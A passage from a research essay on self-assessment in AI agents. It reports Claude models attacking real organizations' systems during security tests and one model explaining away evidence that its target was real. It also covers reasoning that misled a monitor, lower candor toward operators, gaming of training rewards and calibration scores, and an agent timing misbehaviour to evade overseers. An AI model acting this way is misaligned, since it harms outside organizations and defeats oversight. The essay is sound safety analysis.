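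A record for a whole category also misses differences between tasks within it. To test how much a model's individual decisions add, Yang and colleagues shuffled its decisions about whether to delegate within each of the three collections of mathematics problems. This kept the number of problems delegated from each collection the same but made the choice of problems random. The model's real decisions scored 3.4 to 9.6 points higher in macro F1 (on a scale of 100) than the shuffled ones. The advantage over a good record-based router might be smaller, since such a router could delegate every problem from the hardest collection.

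The individual decisions were useful. Qwen3-4B delegated 73 of the 490 problems to a model with 235 billion parameters, which raised accuracy from 69 to 80 percent. Delegating the same number at random gave 72 percent, and sending every problem to the larger model gave 86 percent. An engineer could use the agent's record to rule out some kinds of repair and the agent's own assessment to choose among the rest.

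### Cost, transfer and gaming

A model games a training method when it earns the reward without gaining the intended ability. The last column of the table lists ways a model might do this. The experiments did not test most of them.

| Method | Main cost | Tests on new kinds of task | How an agent could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | 249 tokens per HotpotQA answer, against 92 with the ordinary reward | Six other sets of questions, with better calibration | Deliberate errors, if the reward left out correctness |
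| Training to delegate | Five attempts per training problem, then about 150 tokens per decision | Science, mathematics and Python, with mixed but mostly positive results | Failing on purpose, if developers kept updating the labels |
| Training to confess | Finding violations to check the reports against | No transfer from violations to factual errors | Hiding violations that nobody else can detect |
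| Reinforcement learning on games | Up to 25,000 tokens for a 50-step game | None in the main experiments | Collecting bonuses for exploring without using what it finds |
| Separate classifier | A second large model, or a small classifier that is less accurate | Six other sets of questions, with weaker discrimination | Writing answers that look right to the classifier |
| Routing by past results | Recording and checking enough outcomes | No record for a new kind of task | Describing a hard task as an easy kind |

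Some of this overhead is avoidable. When Damani and colleagues told their trained model to skip its written analysis of uncertainty, it used 113 tokens per answer instead of 249. Its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the 0.37 of the model trained with the ordinary reward.

The risk of gaming depends on whether the agent can influence its own score. Yang and colleagues fixed their labels before training. If they had updated the labels during training, a model could have earned rewards by becoming worse at mathematics and then correctly delegating everything. A separate classifier is safer while it only reads the agent's answers. If developers reward the agent for scoring well on the classifier, the agent may learn to write more convincing answers instead of better ones. Tests of the repair itself are harder to game, as long as the agent can't edit them.

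## What self-assessment can and cannot do for the oversight of agents

Suppose the coding agent's repair stops the double charges but exposes customers' card details. The agent may have judged the change safe. It may have seen a warning about the card data and carried on because the repair was nearly finished. Or it may have exposed the details on purpose and hidden this from the engineer. The harm to customers is the same in each case, but better self-assessment would help much more in some of these cases than in others.

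If the agent judged the change safe, it made an honest error, and a better estimate of its own reliability could have prompted it to ask for a review. In the formula for silent failures, S = F(1 − dc), that improvement would raise d, the chance of flagging a failing task. If the agent saw the warning and carried on, it was reckless. Better monitoring would help less because the agent already had a flag, and the remedy is to raise c, the chance of acting on it.

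The formula doesn't cover deliberate harm. An agent that plants a back door in a working repair has still done its task, so it can tell the engineer that the repair has a 95 percent chance of stopping the double charges and be perfectly calibrated. Asking it about back doors would help only if it answered honestly.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plots real incidents on two related scales: how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and how deceptive it was. An honest error would score low on both, recklessness would score high only on the first, and hidden sabotage would score high on both. To place an incident on the first scale, evaluators have to establish what the agent knew, which can be very hard.

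### Four break-ins during security tests

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's computers. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack.

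Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. In a longer assessment that September, it withdrew this explanation and accepted that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

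A model's judgment about whether the internet is real is about its surroundings, so it is a matter of situational awareness. Metacognition concerns whether the model noticed how weak its grounds for that judgment were, and whether its doubts changed what it did. On this reading, the four models failed at different points.

| Model | What it did | Where self-assessment failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | Monitoring and control |
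| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | Mainly monitoring; its control was unreliable |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted an account | Monitoring: it did not check whether it had permission |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to quit, then broke into an outside system | Control, after the command for quitting failed |

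In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from one of the 15 systems to enter a security company's live database. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run in isolation, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. Although the model was able to read this evidence correctly, its reasoning during the run clearly recognized evidence that the systems were real at only 1 percent of its actions.

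Recognizing that the target might be real would not have been enough to keep the model inside its test environment. Anthropic reran the model from just before it committed to the attack and added signs that the target was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went outside its test environment in about 45 percent of reruns with or without these signs. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, though in 22 percent of these reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

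In one exchange, the model's estimate seems to have followed its action. Anthropic paused a copy of the run and asked how likely it was that the target was real. The model answered 5 percent. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent, or less. Let r be the chance that the target is real, B the gain from solving a simulated exercise, and H the harm of attacking a real company. Continuing is worth

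(1 − r)B − rH,

which at r = 0.05 is positive only if H is less than 19 times B. At r = 0.01 the limit is 99 times. Few overseers would accept even the second figure, since solving an exercise is worth so little. In Nelson and Narens's loop, a judgment steers the action, but here the model kept the action and adjusted the judgment. Across the exchanges in which it had admitted some risk, it retreated from the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back 7 percent of the time.

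The internal research model made more effort to find out whether the internet was real, spending about 50,000 tokens on tests. It counted only 31 percent of its evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy counted 66 percent. The original eventually recognized a real company's name and stopped. That was partly luck, because it backed off in only 5.5 percent of reruns from the same point.

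Self-prediction seems to have been less of a problem. The test environment had shut down the research model's original target. When Anthropic added an instruction that let the model quit without penalty if a fault had made its task impossible, it quit every time within four turns of discovering the loss. It could apparently tell that it had no proper way to succeed. The early Opus 4.6 already had a command for quitting and soundly judged that it should give up, but a fault in the harness kept the run going through eight attempts to quit, and nobody received that judgment. Even so, the fault gave it no good reason to attack another organization's machine.

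Opus 4.7 knew that it was dealing with a real company, and when asked follow-up questions, it said 75 percent of the time that it had authorization. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it did not. A harness could automatically prompt an agent with these questions, but the timing would matter. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

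Newer models do better in a simulated version of these tests. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the models correctly treated at least part of the setting as fake, so the rates may not reflect how they would treat real systems.

### When an agent's account of itself misleads

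Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents and no goal beyond the assigned task, so they are closer to recklessness than to deliberate harm. However, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to follow-up questions, compared with 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. If that difference is real, the model is less candid with the people responsible for it.

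Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's activations into sentences. Of 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, 44 carried a signal that the environment was real. But the tool can produce false statements, and Anthropic regards these results as weak evidence. It trusts its newer methods less than written reasoning and follow-up answers, mainly because researchers have less experience interpreting what the newer methods produce.

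An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a separate language model that reviews records of an agent's work after the fact. This monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50 percent when it saw only the actions and their results. The reasoning's talk of a simulation had led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. In the incident with the internal research model, the reasoning helped the monitor instead. The monitor caught the harm only because the model's reasoning identified it, and flagged nothing when the reasoning was removed.

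So an overseer would have missed one incident by always ignoring an agent's reasoning and a different one by always reading it. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigating if either version raised a flag, would have caught both incidents but produced more false alarms.

The finding about concealment applies only to these four cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute that deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, and a connection left open by mistake can't explain those actions.

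### What outside evaluators rely on

An overseer who doubts what a model reports about itself needs other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), completed in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment (aims or behavior that conflict with what their developers intend). It claims that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing). It also claims that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice, given experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and alignment tests. The argument also relies on safeguards to limit the damage if misalignment is present. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but separately from these claims.

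METR staff reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the report's public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

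This review relied on a company's account of itself rather than a model's. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, but it made no redactions, and they did not change their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who sees only a developer's report can check its reasoning more easily than its facts. For the four break-ins, the company has agreed to give METR much more access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information.

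### Agents that stop to ask

Most agents do more ordinary work, where the practical question is whether they ask for help when they need it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

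Anthropic takes the fact that Claude asks more questions on harder tasks as a sign of some calibration. This evidence is weak, because an agent could ask more questions on hard tasks and still not ask them in the runs that are about to fail. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features may cause some of the stops.

The reasons for stopping also give little evidence of whether the agent knows its limits, because none of the reasons listed is an expectation of failure. The most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent), followed by gathering test results or other diagnostic information (21 percent), clarifying a vague request (13 percent), requesting passwords or access (12 percent) and seeking approval (11 percent). Claude sorted the reasons itself, and privacy rules prevented researchers from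 checking the underlying conversations by hand.

Users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced users do so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Their interruptions show that they are still watching, but they no longer see every step before it happens, so more depends on the agent's own decision to stop. The most common reason for interrupting (32 percent) was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and in some of those cases the agent could presumably have asked first.

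Developers have a commercial reason to discourage questions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It gave the first version practice tasks that the model could not properly complete, and rewarded it only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the second version's training and penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the practice tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. The two versions differed in both respects, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the penalty on questions.

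### Whether self-assessment improves people's trust

Even a well-calibrated warning is useful only if the person who receives it responds sensibly. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed tested this in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), an online experiment with a simulated robot that had to find its way across a grid. Participants could switch at any time between steering the robot themselves and letting it drive. The researchers measured trust by the share of control that participants gave the robot, since people may say they trust a machine and still not rely on it.

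Before the task, some participants received the robot's assessment of its chances of success, calculated with Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, the method from the doughnut truck example. These reports brought participants' trust closer to the robot's actual ability and improved performance. Participants' self-reported trust rose only slightly, so the improvement was mostly in their decisions about when to rely on the robot.

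This is the best evidence here that a forecast made in advance helps the person in charge, but the conditions were favorable because the robot had an explicit model of a small task and no reason to mislead anyone. An overconfident language-model agent could lead people to trust it too much, since people who adjust their trust to an accurate report would probably also adjust it to an inflated one.

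### Whether to promote this research

Seth Herd argues in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop* that better metacognition would help AI systems catch their own errors and could make their alignment more stable. The Mythos 5 incident shows why this is plausible. Over many steps, the model moved from a permitted exercise to an attack on real systems, and it explained away the evidence that it had done so. Regularly rechecking its conclusions from a fresh start might have interrupted this, since fresh copies of the model read most of the same evidence correctly. But stability preserves bad aims as well as good ones, so it is valuable only if the agent's aims were acceptable to begin with.

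Herd accepts that the same skills would make AI systems more capable. Barkan and colleagues identify two dangers. An agent that can foresee failure wastes less effort on plans that won't work, which makes it more useful to someone who wants to misuse it. It is also better at choosing when to misbehave.

A made-up example shows how much the second danger could matter. Suppose an agent with a harmful aim has 100 opportunities to act on it, and its overseers would catch it in 70. The agent values success at 1 and getting caught at −9, so it acts only when it estimates its chance of success at above 90 percent. If it can't tell the opportunities apart and correctly gives each one a 30 percent chance, it never acts. If it knows exactly which ones would succeed, it acts on those 30 and is never caught. If it is overconfident and gives every opportunity a 95 percent chance, it starts acting at once,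 and its overseers have a 97 percent chance of catching it within three attempts. The overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues measured in current models would give overseers some protection against an agent like this, and successful research on self-prediction would remove that protection.

Developers can respond by giving the forecast to people and withholding it from the agent, as Israelsen and colleagues do with the truck. A separate program that predicts the coding agent's failures could also report only to the engineer. This keeps much of the benefit for honest errors but gives up self-control, because the agent doesn't receive the warning that would tell it to stop. The agent may also have the information anyway, since the activations that Mammen and colleagues studied already predicted success better than the agents' output did.

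Another reply is that predicting whether a repair will pass its tests is a different task from predicting whether a monitor will miss a back door. Wang found little transfer of self-knowledge between subjects, and Yang and colleagues found uneven transfer. But poor transfer in current models is weak protection, particularly if researchers are trying to improve it.

Companies may develop self-prediction on their own, because customers want reliable agents. It is less clear that they will develop self-control, given that Anthropic's employees preferred the version of Mythos 5 whose training discouraged questions. Research on getting agents to stop may therefore need more outside support than research on getting them to forecast well. It also adds less to the dangers that Barkan and colleagues describe.

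The case for research on self-assessment seems strong while honest error and recklessness cause most of the harm, but it weakens as agents get better at hiding what they do. METR's reviewers judged the present risk to be low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited. Among other capabilities, covert action would require an agent to be able to predict its own success. It would therefore make sense for developers to test how well an agent can forecast whether it would evade a monitor, and to treat a high score as a warning.

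### What happens when self-reports count

If developers or customers choose agents partly by their self-assessment scores, agents may earn good scores without becoming more trustworthy. The damage could start with the choice of tasks. Suppose the coding agent forecasts an 80 percent chance of success on each of 100 repairs and succeeds on 60. Its calibration error is 0.20, and its AUROC is 0.5 because all the forecasts are equal. Now suppose it also splits off 300 trivial steps, such as opening a file, forecasts 100 percent for each, and completes them all. If the evaluator counts these steps as tasks, then

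calibration error = (100/400) × 0.20 = 0.05,

AUROC = (300 + 60 × 0.5)/360 ≈ 0.92.

Both scores now look excellent, although the agent's forecasts for the repairs are as uninformative as before.

Training that rewards honest reports can make some of this harder, but it can score only reports that someone can check. An agent rewarded for asking questions could ask many that don't matter, and one rewarded for satisfying a monitor could learn to write reasoning that persuades it. Mythos 5's reasoning did persuade a monitor, without any known training for that purpose. An agent might also assess itself carefully only when it recognizes a test. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its risk argument that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. An evaluator can reduce these risks by setting the task list in advance, mixing the tests into ordinary work, and using outcomes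 the agent can't alter.
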